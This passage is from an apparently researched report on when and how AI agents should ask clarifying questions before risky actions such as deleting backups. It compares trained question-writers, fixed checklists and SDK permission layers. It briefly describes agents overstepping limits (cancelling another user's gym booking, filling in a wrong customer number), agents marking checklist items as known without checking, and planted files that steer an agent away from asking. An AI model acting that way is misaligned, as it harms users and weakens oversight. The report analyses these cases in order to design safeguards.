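The 2018 method assumes that the robot has a permitted way to reach its goal. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) dropped that assumption in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. The robot asks about one thing at a time, with questions such as "Can I move box b1 away?", until it finds a permitted plan or can show that there isn't one.

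Their numbers also apply to the backups. Suppose the agent can free enough space only by deleting the server image together with either the mail archive or a video folder. It estimates a 50% chance of permission for the server image and 60% for each of the others. If it starts with the file the manager is most likely to let go, it will ask 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the server image, it will ask 1.7, because both plans need that file and a single "no" rules out both. So the best first question can be the one most likely to show that the job can't be done.

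Unlike an office agent, the robot knows exactly what each of its actions will change, and someone has given it a complete list of the things in the building that could matter. The agent in the backup folder has to notice for itself that accounting's archive is separate and has a different owner. The search can also become slow, because in the worst case the number of plans doubles with each item on the list. But an agent can apply the central rule without the mathematics by leaving alone whatever it hasn't asked about and can't restore.

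### Which questions people can answer

Even a question about an important detail is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. In their software study *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing details hinder an agent and which questions users can answer. They used the results to train CLARITI, a small model that only writes clarifying questions.

Researchers started with 112 software issues, mostly bug reports, that expert reviewers had marked as badly underspecified. They sorted the missing information into six kinds: what is going wrong, what should happen instead, how to implement the fix, outside material such as linked documentation, the steps that reproduce the fault, and the software versions involved.

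It is unclear which kind of information people leave out most often. The paper's table of categories lists 65% for error information and 33% for expected behaviour, but its text reverses the two figures. Neither figure is reliable enough to cite until the researchers correct the table or the text. The discrepancy also affects their argument that people's most common omissions aren't the ones that hurt the agent most. If the table is right, error information is both the most common omission and the most harmful one, and much of that mismatch disappears.

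Vijayvargiya and colleagues measured the harm by having GPT-5 rewrite 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, three times each with different kinds of detail removed. On a sample of 700 rewrites, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% with the full text to 23.7% with details missing. They trained statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information present, and used Shapley values, which divide credit among contributing factors, to weight each kind. The weights' margins of error overlap, so the order below is only a rough guide.

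| Missing information | Weight | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of CLARITI's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Reproduction steps | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

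For the other half of the study, GPT-5 and a smaller version, GPT-5 nano, wrote questions about the shortened issues. GPT-5 then judged whether the full issue contained the answer to each question, as a stand-in for what the issue's writer would know. Answerable questions tended to ask for evidence the user could paste in ("Share the stack trace"), an exact value ("Which Python version?"), a small example, or something the user could run and report. Unanswerable ones tended to ask about the program's inner workings ("What is the middleware execution order?"), ask for a judgement ("What is the optimal version?") or ask for far too much ("Describe your entire architecture"). The differences were statistically significant but small.

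CLARITI first learned by imitating 3,000 examples. At that stage it often asked about things the issue already said, or fell back on stock questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and learns from their scores. Another model scored each set of questions on four measures:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer.
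- **Diversity:** the share that don't resemble other questions in the set or in recent sets for other issues.
- **Answerability:** the share that the full issue answers.
- **Relevance:** the average weight of the kinds of information the questions ask about.

The reward is the average of the four measures. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on redundancy or diversity gets no credit for the later measures. Without this early filter, the model could score well on answerability by asking about things it had already read, because the full issue also answers redundant questions.

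The coding agent solved 22.4% of 250 test issues with no questions and 41.6% with the full text. It solved 35.6% with GPT-5's questions, an average of 5.1 per issue, and 36.8% with CLARITI's, an average of 3.0. The agent solved only three more issues with CLARITI's questions, so they helped about as much as GPT-5's, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer. On one issue where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, CLARITI asked none.

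CLARITI's efficiency seems to come from choosing better subjects to ask about. By the researchers' measure, only about 37% of its questions were answerable, almost exactly the same as for GPT-5. When CLARITI was trained without the answerability score, the share of issues the agent solved fell to 24.4%, which Vijayvargiya and colleagues take as evidence that unanswerable questions do harm. Unanswerable questions can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 nano's questions were no more answerable and the agent solved 29.6% of the issues with them. When CLARITI was trained without the relevance score, the agent solved 32.0%.

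The simulated user in these tests answered from the full text of the issue, so it was never forgetful, impatient or wrong. The weights also come from software repair tasks, so a developer building an office agent shouldn't reuse them, but could copy the method by removing details from past tasks and measuring which omissions harm the results most.

### Training a model to ask

CLARITI's reward is based on the questions themselves, while two other methods from 2026 score a question by how much closer the reply brings a model to the right answer.

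Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, call their method CIGAsk and apply it to answering questions from tables, passages and general knowledge. Every training example has a known correct answer. After the simulated user replies, a frozen copy of the model calculates how probable that correct answer is with the reply and without it. The reward for the question is based on

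log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

A reply that raises the probability from 20% to 60% scores log 3, or about 1.1, before weighting, while one that only repeats the request scores about zero. Li and colleagues keep the scoring copy frozen so that the standard doesn't shift as the model learns. Results were much worse when they let the model in training do the scoring.

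This reward teaches the model what to ask but not when, since it doesn't cover conversations in which the model never asks. The model therefore gets a further reward of 0.3 whenever it asks about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one, and gets nothing extra for answering a clear request directly.

On 1,952 questions about financial tables, the larger CIGAsk model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Before training, the same base model, prompted to choose whether to ask, asked about more of the clear requests (41%) than the ambiguous ones (33%). Answer quality, measured from 0 to 1 by overlap with the correct wording, rose from 0.481 to 0.795 with training. Without the timing reward, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the reward for useful replies, it still asked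 often, but its answers after asking were worse (0.700 against 0.768).

CIGAsk still asks too much. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at those rates about three in five of its questions will be about requests that were already clear. Li and colleagues trained each model once, with a cooperative simulated user, and the largest model had about 9 billion parameters.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, from June 2026, applies a similar reward to agents that use tools. A separate small model, the clarifier, watches an agent handle customer requests for a shop or an airline and can ask the customer a question. Its reward is the rise in the log-probability of the customer's true goal, averaged over the goal's words so that longer goals don't count for more. The reward is zero if it asks nothing. The simulated customer gives details only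 in reply to specific, relevant questions. Otherwise, the clarifier could earn high rewards by asking for "more details" every time.

Across five agents, average success rose from 23.6% without a clarifier to 27.3% with the trained one, which asked 1.2 questions per task and lengthened the whole interaction by only 0.3 steps. With an untrained clarifier more than four times as large, which asked 2.6 questions per task, average success was 23.0%, slightly lower than with no clarifier. The airline test had only 50 tasks, so the gains for individual agents are uncertain.

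One comparison in that paper shows that a question can look good to a reader and still not get the agent what it needs. The researchers trained another clarifier with a reward from a language model that rated the quality of each question. With that clarifier, the agent succeeded 13.2% of the time, less than the 15.4% it managed with no questions at all. With the clarifier trained on information gain, it succeeded 17.8% of the time.

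The rewards in all three methods measure success at the task, not harm avoided. CLARITI learns to ask for the details that best predict a working repair. CIGAsk and the clarifier learn to ask for whatever brings the model closest to the correct answer or goal, and no mistake counts as worse than another. Training a clarifier this way on office work would not teach it to favor the question about accounting's archive over one about the report format. Developers could try multiplying the reward by the loss a wrong guess would cause, though none of these papers tests that. Until someone does, a developer who uses such a model should have it propose questions, then rank them by value in a separate step.

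### Wording the question

A clarifying question can be about the right subject and still be useless. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers two years. An untrained model asks whether the user could provide more context. The user repeats that the request is about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gives a wrong total. CIGAsk asks which period the user means, learns that it is 2019, and finds the right figure.

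Here are four ways the agent could ask the manager about accounting's archive:

| | Wording | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "Could you give me more details about the clean-up?" | She repeats that she wants the old backups gone. |
| Unanswerable | "Do any restore jobs still depend on these archives?" | She doesn't know what a restore job is, and may guess. |
| Leading | "The 2023 files are out of date, so I can delete them, right?" | She agrees, without learning that there is no other copy. |
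| Good | "I can't find another copy of accounts-2023.zip. If I delete it, nobody can restore it. Does accounting still need it?" | She can say yes, say no, or find out from accounting. |

The good question begins with what the agent found, because the manager, like Grigorev, may not know about it. It names the file, states what will happen, and asks about one thing. If the agent also needs to check what counts as old, it should ask separately, because a quick "yes" to a combined question could apply to either part. In one of CLARITI's test cases, GPT-5 nano made the mistake of asking about the build process, the exact commands and any custom scripts in a single question.

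The question also asks for a fact about accounting's needs, which the manager can find out, and leaves the technical conclusion to the agent. Asking her "Is this archive redundant?" would make her do the agent's job. If she is unlikely to know what accounting needs, the agent should lower its estimate of the question's value. A question that would save 50 is worth about 15 if there is only a 30% chance that she can answer it. Somebody in accounting may be better to ask.

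If the agent offers answers to choose from, each one should lead to a different action. In a question about deletion, "Keep it", "Delete it permanently" and "I don't know" do that. "Delete it" and "Remove it to save space" lead to the same action, and offering both would make deletion look like the expected choice. The agent should include "I don't know" whenever a wrong answer could do lasting damage. It shouldn't label deletion as the recommended option, because the options offered can influence what people choose.

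The advice on leading questions has less evidence behind it than the advice on vague and unanswerable ones. Tests with simulated users would probably miss the harm a leading question does, because a simulated user takes its answers from a full description, while a real user may accept the suggestion to be agreeable or to save time. A developer can check for this harm by asking real users two versions of the same question, one that suggests keeping the file and one that suggests deleting it, and seeing whether the answers change.

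## Questions written in advance compared with questions the AI writes

A good question about accounts-2023.zip names the file, which developers did not know about when they built the agent, so the model has to write the question. But a developer could easily have written "Does anyone else use this folder?" years earlier, and the host application could ask it whether or not the model detected the archive. Developers have written questions in advance since the 1970s, and the method still has considerable advantages.

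### Slot filling

Slot filling is the established way to ask questions written in advance. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, trace it to GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977. Developers list all the information a program needs to do a task. Each item is a slot, and the slots for one task make up a frame. A frame for booking flights has slots for the two cities and for the dates and times of departure and arrival. Each slot accepts one type of value, such as a city or a date, and has a question attached, such as "What day would you like to leave?"

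If a customer types "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday", the program fills four slots from that sentence and asks only about the empty ones. Early commercial systems asked questions until every slot was full, then searched a database and reported the results. Most commercial assistants used prewritten questions until recently. More sophisticated systems generate the wording, but developers still decide what the questions are about by defining the slots.

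A frame for deleting files might have slots for the folder, the cutoff age and anyone else who uses the files. The manager's request to clear out the old backups leaves the last two empty, so the program would ask about both without having detected anything unusual about this particular folder.

A full frame can still be wrong. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a user asks for an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104, and the program records 11:30. Every slot is filled, so the program doesn't ask about the time. Developers can have it read the details back and ask "Is that correct?", which catches such errors but is slow and awkward if it happens every time.

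### The case for fixed questions

A 2026 proposal by one person on Hugging Face's forum, *If unsure, ask. Never guess*, applies much the same idea to AI agents. It includes no test results, but it makes an unusually direct argument against letting the model write the important questions.

Under the proposal, an agent goes through up to three checklists before every action. One applies to all actions and covers when the action should run, what the user calls it and what the system calls it. The tool's provider writes another, with precautions such as whether anyone can undo the action. The user can add a third, with rules such as "Tell me which files will be changed before making changes." The agent marks each item as known or unknown. If anything is unknown, it asks the user or waits.

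In a reply to objections, *If unsure, ask. Never guess* argues that an AI may never write the question that matters because it "does not reliably know what it does not know". The paper therefore says providers and users should write the required questions, with developers, organisations or regulators adding items where safety or law is involved.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when agents should hold back from acting, cites further evidence that models overlook gaps. In one benchmark, ten language models asked too few clarifying questions and did worse as conversations got longer. In another test, agents tended to invent missing values for their tools when they should have asked for them. But the size of the problem depends on the model. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5 Coder recognised that an instruction to "organize" some data left the sort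 order open, while a weaker model sorted it in ascending order. Developers with very capable models have less reason to worry about missed gaps, and the proposal lets them shorten the checklist.

The proposal also compares an agent with an old-fashioned web form. The form collected values, guaranteed that they came from the user, and could not be submitted while a required field was empty. An agent that works from ordinary language collects the values but loses the other two protections, because the model can fill an empty field with something plausible. In the proposal's example, an agent asked to move "Sarah's appointment" called the booking system with customer number 1842 instead of 1482. An ordinary check for missing values would not have caught the error, because the field was filled and the number looked valid.

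The suggested remedy is to record where each value came from. An agent may take a value from the user's answers, the instruction, earlier settings, measurements or the record of a previous action, but it must never make one up. In the proposal's example of a bank transfer, the instruction gives the amount and the bank's system gives the balance. No source gives the recipient's account, so it stays unknown and the agent delays the transfer.

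The proposer concedes that the people who write a checklist may leave something out, and that the AI may match the same situation to different items on different occasions. For both problems, the proposer suggests keeping records and holding someone accountable afterwards, but this won't recover the manager's files.

The matching problem also weakens the claim that the AI's blind spots no longer matter. An agent that assumes nobody else uses the folder can mark that item as known and carry on. Requiring a source for every answer makes this harder. Another contributor to the forum thread suggests also having separate software decide whether the answers are good enough, so that the model can help fill in the checklist but can't approve its own work.

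### The case for generated questions

The main argument for generated questions is that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. In an example from the forum proposal, a user asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent cancelled the booking of the person ahead of that user on the waiting list. According to the proposer, the agent broke no rule, because none limited it to cancelling the user's own bookings. As the proposer says, the gym's software should have refused the cancellation. But a model that reviewed the cancellation first might have asked whether the user really wanted to take someone else's place, even though no developer had thought of the question.

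That uncertainty matters because the user can't easily notice a missing question. If the agent doesn't ask the manager about the backups, she can't tell whether it found nothing to worry about or never looked.

Generated questions can also be more specific. The manager may answer no to "Does anyone else use this folder?" without much thought, but if the question names accounts-2023.zip, she may remember whose file it is. Developers can get some of this benefit from a template with a blank, such as "I can't find another copy of [file]. Does anyone still need it?" Software can fill in the name after searching for duplicates. But a template works only for a hazard that the developers have already thought of.

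The range of tasks is a harder problem for advocates of fixed questions. A flight-booking program needs one frame, or perhaps a few, but an office agent might delete backups, draft a contract and change the payroll in one day. The proposal spreads the work by having each provider write a list of questions for its own actions. However, the provider of a delete command doesn't know that a particular office keeps its accounts among the backups, and the people in the office who know this may never think to write it down.

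The table below compares the two approaches when each is used alone.

| | Fixed questions | Generated questions |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen hazards | Covered whenever the rule for asking applies | Covered when the model notices them |
| Unforeseen hazards | Mostly missed | Sometimes covered |
| Number of questions | Grows with the list, including irrelevant ones | Often smaller, but hard to predict |
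| Consistency | Same wording every time | Varies between runs, models and host applications |
| Auditability | A reviewer can see which item the agent skipped | A log shows what the agent asked, with no record of what it overlooked |
| Testability | Developers can try every question and branch | Developers can only test samples |
| Manipulation | Planted text can't change the wording, but may supply a false answer | Planted text can change the wording or prevent the question |

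Questions written in advance are easier to test, because a developer can confirm that a rule in ordinary software blocks every deletion until someone answers a question. If the AI writes the question, the developer has to run the agent many times and count how often it asks. If the agent asks about the archive in all 100 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because an agent that fails 3% of the time has a 4.8% chance of passing all 100. Questions written in advance lose some of this advantage if the model decides which checklist items count as known, since the developer then has to test those judgements by sampling too.

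Both kinds of agent can also be manipulated. Suppose a text file in the backup folder says that accounting has confirmed the archives are obsolete. An attacker may have planted it, or it may just be out of date. After reading it, an agent that writes its own questions could decide not to ask, or could write a leading question that repeats the false claim. An agent with a fixed list could mark the item as known. Fixed wording protects the manager only if the host application shows her the question regardless, or accepts answers only from sources it trusts. Attackers who can read the list can also look for a kind of damage that it doesn't mention.

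### How many questions each approach needs

Adapting to the user's answers can save them a lot of time. This doesn't require a model to write the questions, though people sometimes cite the time saved as a reason for generating them.

Suppose the manager's cutoff is a whole number of months from one to sixteen, and the agent may only ask whether it is more than some number of months. A fixed list must contain 15 questions, from "More than one month?" to "More than fifteen months?", because only "More than six months?" distinguishes a cutoff of six months from one of seven, and every other neighbouring pair also needs its own question.

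An adaptive agent needs four yes-or-no questions to find the right answer among 16 possibilities. It first asks "More than eight months?", which leaves eight. If the answer is no, it asks "More than four months?", and it keeps halving the possibilities until one is left. Three questions wouldn't be enough, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible combinations.

A fixed list of four is also possible if the questions can be about any group of dates. The agent numbers the cutoffs from 0 to 15, writes each number in binary and asks about one binary digit at a time. The questions would be:

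- Is it 9 to 16 months?
- Is it 5 to 8 months, or 13 to 16?
- Is it 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12, 15 or 16 months?
- Is it an even number of months?

A manager who means six months would answer no, yes, no, yes, and no other cutoff gives that pattern. But people are likely to answer such questions badly. The third looks like a puzzle, and a wrong answer to the first would change the cutoff from six months to fourteen.

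The drop from 15 questions to four doesn't justify having a model write the questions, because developers can write the adaptive version themselves in a few lines of code. The best solution is a date field in the host application, which is even simpler and gets the manager's answer with one question.

A model can sometimes reduce the number of questions further by using context. If it has good reason to think there is a 70% chance that the manager means three months, it can start by asking "Three months?" If that's right, one question is enough. If not, 15 possibilities remain and the agent needs at most four more questions, so the average is at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 questions. This requires a good estimate, which models often lack. Developers could get a similar estimate from records of what earlier users chose.

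Unlike the shorter lists, the long list can reveal a mistaken answer. If the manager says her cutoff is more than nine months but not more than six, the agent can tell that at least one answer is wrong. Answers to the four adaptive questions can't contradict each other, so the agent can't detect a mistake. If an error would be permanent, the agent should repeat the final cutoff back to her before it deletes anything.

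### How much the two approaches cover together

Using both approaches should catch more hazards than using either alone, but how many more depends on whether they miss the same ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 hazards, a fixed list misses 100 and the model misses 200. Using both would still miss 100 if the model misses every hazard the list does, but would miss none if the two sets of missed hazards don't overlap.

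If the misses are independent, the model also misses 20% of the 100 hazards that aren't on the list, so the two together miss 20 hazards out of 1,000, or 2%. If the model instead misses all 100, the combined miss rate is 10%, which is no better than the list alone but half the model's own miss rate of 20%.

The result is probably somewhere in between. The misses will overlap more if developers asked a similar model to draft the list, or if some hazards are so obscure that both people and models tend to miss them. They will overlap less if the list covers general dangers and the model focuses on details of the case, such as the one file with no backup.

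A developer can measure the overlap by collecting past accidents that the list would have missed and checking how often the agent asks about them. If the agent overlooks 60% of those, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.60 = 6%, three times the 2% expected if the list and the agent missed hazards independently. The developer should also look at which hazards remain, because even 2% could include the most expensive ones.

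### What surgical checklists suggest

No published experiment seems to directly compare fixed with generated clarifying questions on the same agents and tasks and count the harm that each prevents. Studies of question selection compare methods of choosing questions or training agents to ask them, mostly by whether the agent finishes its task. Surgery offers some evidence on one half of the comparison, whether a fixed list prevents harm.

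*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a 19-item World Health Organization checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. Surgical teams went through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The researchers followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the list and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

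These figures are impressive for a one-page checklist, but the study wasn't randomised. The hospitals were also told about their own weaknesses, trained their staff and introduced team briefings, any of which could have helped. Haynes and colleagues acknowledge that staff may have done better because they knew they were being studied. The share of patients for whom teams carried out all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked rose from 34.2% to 56.7%, so teams using the checklist still missed at least one step for more than two patients in five.

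The results from Ontario were much less encouraging. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations from before and after 101 hospitals adopted checklists. The province had decided to publish each hospital's rate of checklist use. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The data don't rule out a modest benefit, since they are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise.

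One likely reason for the difference is that staff can tick a list without doing what's on it. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after the first few months, but the province required no team training. In an editorial that accompanied the Ontario study, covered in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, doubted self-reports of full compliance. The review *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* found a similar gap elsewhere. Teams started the list in over 90% of cases, but completion varied widely, and they carried out the final stage less than half the time.

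Urbach and colleagues also cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it for only 39% of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklists were complete. Urbach and colleagues think selection, rather than the checklist itself, probably explains much of this difference. For example, staff may skip the list in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die.

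We can't infer anything about AI agents from the percentages, but the problem of empty compliance applies to them directly. An agent can mark every item as known without checking, just as a hurried nurse can tick every box. Unlike a hospital, the host application can refuse to run a command until it has an answer, but it can't make the manager think before she gives one. She is also less likely to know the answer than the members of a surgical team, who generally know the answers to the questions on their list. Surgical lists mostly remind experts of familiar steps, so this evidence concerns foreseen hazards and is of little use for unforeseen ones.

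Most items on the World Health Organization's list are fixed checks, such as whether the patient has a known allergy, but some are open. Before the incision, the surgeon reviews critical and unexpected steps, and the anaesthesia staff raise any concerns specific to the patient. The list sets when they speak and on what subject, and the staff who can see the case decide what to say.

### Combining the two

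A developer can build an agent in the same way, with a short fixed set of questions for known grave hazards and generated questions for everything else. With the backups, it could work like this:

1. The agent looks through the folder and proposes to delete 31 files permanently.
2. The host application recognises a permanent deletion and holds the command.
3. It requires answers to two fixed questions: "Does anyone outside your team use these files?" and "Is there a legal or audit reason to keep any of them?" The agent can supply an answer only by pointing to a source that the application trusts. Otherwise, the manager sees the question.
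4. A fixed instruction tells the model to look for anything about these particular files that would make deletion a mistake. It finds that accounts-2023.zip has no second copy, and writes a question about it.
5. The host application runs the command only when it has answers to the fixed questions and to any that the model added.

The manager still gets the question about other users if the model fails at step 4, and the model might notice missing duplicates even if the developers never thought about them.

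A software practitioner describes a similar division of labour for a retailer's customer-service assistant in *Handling Ambiguous Questions With Clarification*. When a customer types "can I cancel?", slot filling holds the request until the customer says whether that means one item or the whole subscription. General questions about the retailer's policies don't break down into slots, so the model judges whether it has enough information and names whatever is missing. The post also warns that when asking is just another tool, it happens only if the model chooses to use it. That is the main reason to have ordinary software enforce the fixed part. The post presents a design but no measured results.

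The most obvious drawback of fixed questions is extra interruptions. With the earlier figures, each question counts as a loss of 5 and a lost archive as a loss of 1,000. Even if the manager always answers correctly, a fixed question is worth asking only if it prevents a lost archive more than once in every 200 deletions. If only one deletion in 1,000 would destroy something important, asking every time adds up to a loss of 5,000 to prevent a loss of 1,000.

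A narrower rule can fix this. Suppose the host application asks only when a file has no other copy, which is true of one deletion in 20, and the dangerous deletion is always among them. It then asks 50 times in 1,000 deletions, at a cost of 250, and still saves 1,000. The rule depends on a reliable search for duplicates, because the application won't ask about a dangerous file if the search wrongly reports that another copy exists.

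The manager could also get used to clicking through fixed questions if they appear often, as users seem to do with approval prompts. If the model's questions appear in the same kind of box, she may click through those too, and the combination could be less safe than expected from the calculation of combined misses. This is a reason to keep the fixed set to two or three questions and show them only before serious actions.

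The two parts can also interfere with each other in the model's context. The model needs to see the fixed questions and their answers, or it may ask the manager the same thing twice. But once it reads that nobody outside her team uses the files, it may stop looking for signs that somebody does. If the folder contains a file with accounting's name on it, which conflicts with her answer, the agent should tell her what it found and ask again. Developers can include this in the fixed instruction at step 4, though they would have to test whether the model follows it.

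Someone also has to maintain the list. After every accident, people will want to add a question, but hardly anyone will feel responsible for removing one. A developer could review the list every few months against the record of answers. If a question has never changed what the agent did, it probably needs a narrower rule for when to ask it. But the developer should hesitate to remove it, because a worthwhile question about a rare disaster may not change what the agent does in several hundred deletions.

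## What developers decide and what the AI decides

In the combined design for the backups, a developer wrote the rule that pauses a permanent deletion, and the model wrote the question about accounts-2023.zip. Real products split the work in a similar way. Developers who don't know how the work is split can easily disable a safeguard they think is still in place.

### How one developer kit divides the work

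Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package of code for building agents on its Claude models, includes the question tool described earlier. The model writes the questions, and the host application only displays them. Anthropic explains that developers who want to ask every user about legal holds have to do so separately in their own code. The kit from Qoder, which makes a rival coding agent, works the same way.

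Developers still make most of the decisions about when and whether questions reach the user:

| What the developer sets | What it controls | With the backups |
|---|---|---|
| List of tools | Whether the agent can ask at all | The question tool must be on the list |
| Written instructions | When the model considers asking | "Ask before deleting any file that has no other copy" |
| Planning mode | Whether the agent explores and proposes a plan before it changes anything | The manager sees the 31 files before the agent touches them |
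| Permission rules | Which actions run, need approval or never run | No deletions in accounting's own folder |
| Hooks, which are pieces of code that run before an action | Any check the developer can program | Refuse a deletion until a search for duplicates has finished |
| Custom tools | Forms with the developer's own wording | The two fixed questions about other users and legal duties |

When the model tries to use a tool, Anthropic's software goes through up to six steps, and their order matters. It first runs the hooks, then applies rules that deny an action, rules that require approval, the permission mode, and rules that allow an action. If none of these determines whether the tool can run, the software calls a function in the host application, which usually asks the user.

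If a developer puts a check for dangerous deletions in that last function but also turns on the mode that accepts file edits automatically, the agent can delete the accounting archive without the check running. In that mode, Anthropic's software approves most file operations in the working folder at the fourth step, including deletions with `rm`. The same check in a hook would have blocked the deletion, because hooks run first and their refusals hold even in the mode that bypasses permissions.

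The host application can also change a command before it runs. For example, a developer might turn every permanent deletion into a move to a recoverable folder. But Anthropic notes that the model receives the result without being told about the change, so the agent could tell the manager that it had freed 400 gigabytes when the files were still on the drive. Rejecting the deletion with a message explaining that files must go to the recoverable folder is safer, because the model can then adjust its plan and its report.

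### How an agent loses the ability to ask

A developer who wants a cautious agent may give it only a few tools, such as those for reading and searching files. If the developer leaves the question tool off that list, the agent can't use it. This mistake is easy to make because the kit has another setting with a similar name, `allowed_tools`, which approves the listed tools in advance but leaves the others available. The agent otherwise works normally, so people may not notice that it has stopped asking. It can still put a question in its final message, which is fine in a chat, but after an overnight job the manager wouldn't read the question until the next morning, when the work was finished.

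The "don't ask" mode denies every request for approval, which is sensible for an agent that runs unattended, but it also blocks the model's clarifying questions. If the developer has approved deletions in advance, the agent can delete files but can't ask about them first. Developers who use this mode should therefore leave irreversible actions off the approved list.

Agents can also hand part of a job to a second agent, called a subagent. In Anthropic's kit, subagents don't have the question tool. If a subagent cleaning the backup folder finds a file with no other copy, it can only mention this when it reports back, perhaps after deleting the file. The developer can have subagents only search and leave the deleting to the main agent, which can ask first.

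A developer can't accidentally let the AI's questions through unanswered, because Anthropic has made sure they go to the host application even when a rule approves the question tool in advance. The provider of an outside tool can have calls to that tool treated the same way. For example, the firm that runs the office's storage could make sure that no developer approves permanent deletion in advance. A company can also require approval for some connected services, whatever the developer's rules allow.

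### What the laboratory decides

The laboratory that trains a model shapes its tendency to ask or guess before developers start using it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how they want their models to behave.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives every instruction one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user or guideline. Nobody can override a root instruction, but context alone can override a guideline, as when a user's request that the model talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* records that the February 2025 edition made stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions a guideline. A developer who writes "finish the job without bothering the user" may therefore switch off clarifying questions altogether, including the one about the archive. The low rank makes sense for a company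 whose customers use the same model for very different tasks, such as writing poems and running payrolls, but it makes the default a weak safeguard.

OpenAI has since added principles for agents. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the September 2025 edition compares an agent to a consultant working under an agreed scope of work. The agent may act only with the user's explicit or implicit agreement on permitted actions, subgoals and costs. It should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones.

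These principles allow an agent to act without asking about every unclear detail. OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling side effects, and to weigh caution against finishing quickly (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). An agent that follows this advice could choose a ninety-day cutoff itself, as long as it moved the files somewhere recoverable and told the manager. It would have much less reason to choose the cutoff itself if it were going to delete the files permanently.

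OpenAI's summary of the August 2026 edition lists no change to the principles on scope or side effects, but mentions clearer guidance on handling false or unsupported premises. That could help with the backups. The manager's request assumes that the files are spare copies, but the agent can't find another copy of accounts-2023.zip. An agent that checks the premise of a request has a reason to speak up even if the instruction seems clear.

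By default, the *Model Spec* also gives no authority to text that an agent reads in a file. In October 2025, OpenAI clarified that a model may sometimes treat such text as having implicit authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. A note in the folder that reads "Accounting: keep until the audit" would seem to qualify. A note that reads "safe to delete" deserves more suspicion, because if it was false, the deleted files would be lost permanently.

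Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement and less on ranked instructions. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks, where waiting for a person wastes time, Claude should look for ways to keep working in the meantime. Anthropic says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action.

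In the backup case, the two companies' advice leads an agent to much the same behaviour. It would choose the report format without asking, and stop before permanently deleting the archive. OpenAI's ranking makes it easier for a developer to work out which instruction takes priority. Anthropic's approach is harder to predict, but may cope better with cases that nobody ranked.

Neither document guarantees what a model will do. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully match the *Model Spec*. Training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach something else, no training covers every situation, and a model can behave well in training for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. A developer should treat these documents as statements of intent and check how the particular model behaves.

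### A mixed design: Magentic-UI

Magentic-UI is an experimental agent from Microsoft Research that browses the web, writes code and handles files. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a way for developers and a model to share the decision about when a person must approve an action. Developers sort each type of action into one of three groups:

- **Always irreversible**, such as uploading a file. The user must approve it.
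- **Never irreversible**, such as scrolling a page. It runs at once.
- **Maybe irreversible**, such as clicking a button. A separate language model, the judge, looks at the proposed action and decides whether the user must approve it.

This makes sense because developers know what scrolling does on every page, but clicking a button might open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Telling which requires looking at the page, which the judge can do.

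Developers need to sort actions into these groups carefully, though. Suppose an office agent takes 1,000 "maybe" actions a month and 20 of them would do lasting harm. If the judge catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 5% of the rest, it will let one harmful action through each month. The user will also see 68 approval requests, 49 of them unnecessary, and may start approving them without reading. Developers can prevent misses like these by putting permanent deletion in the "always" group. Wrongly marking an action "never" is a worse mistake, because neither the judge nor the user will check it. A new tool should start in the "always" group until someone has worked out what it can do.

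The action guard's approval requests often don't reveal a misunderstanding, so Magentic-UI handles misunderstandings separately. Before starting, the lead agent considers whether the task is clear and asks a question if it isn't. It then shows the user a plan, which the user can edit and must accept before work begins.

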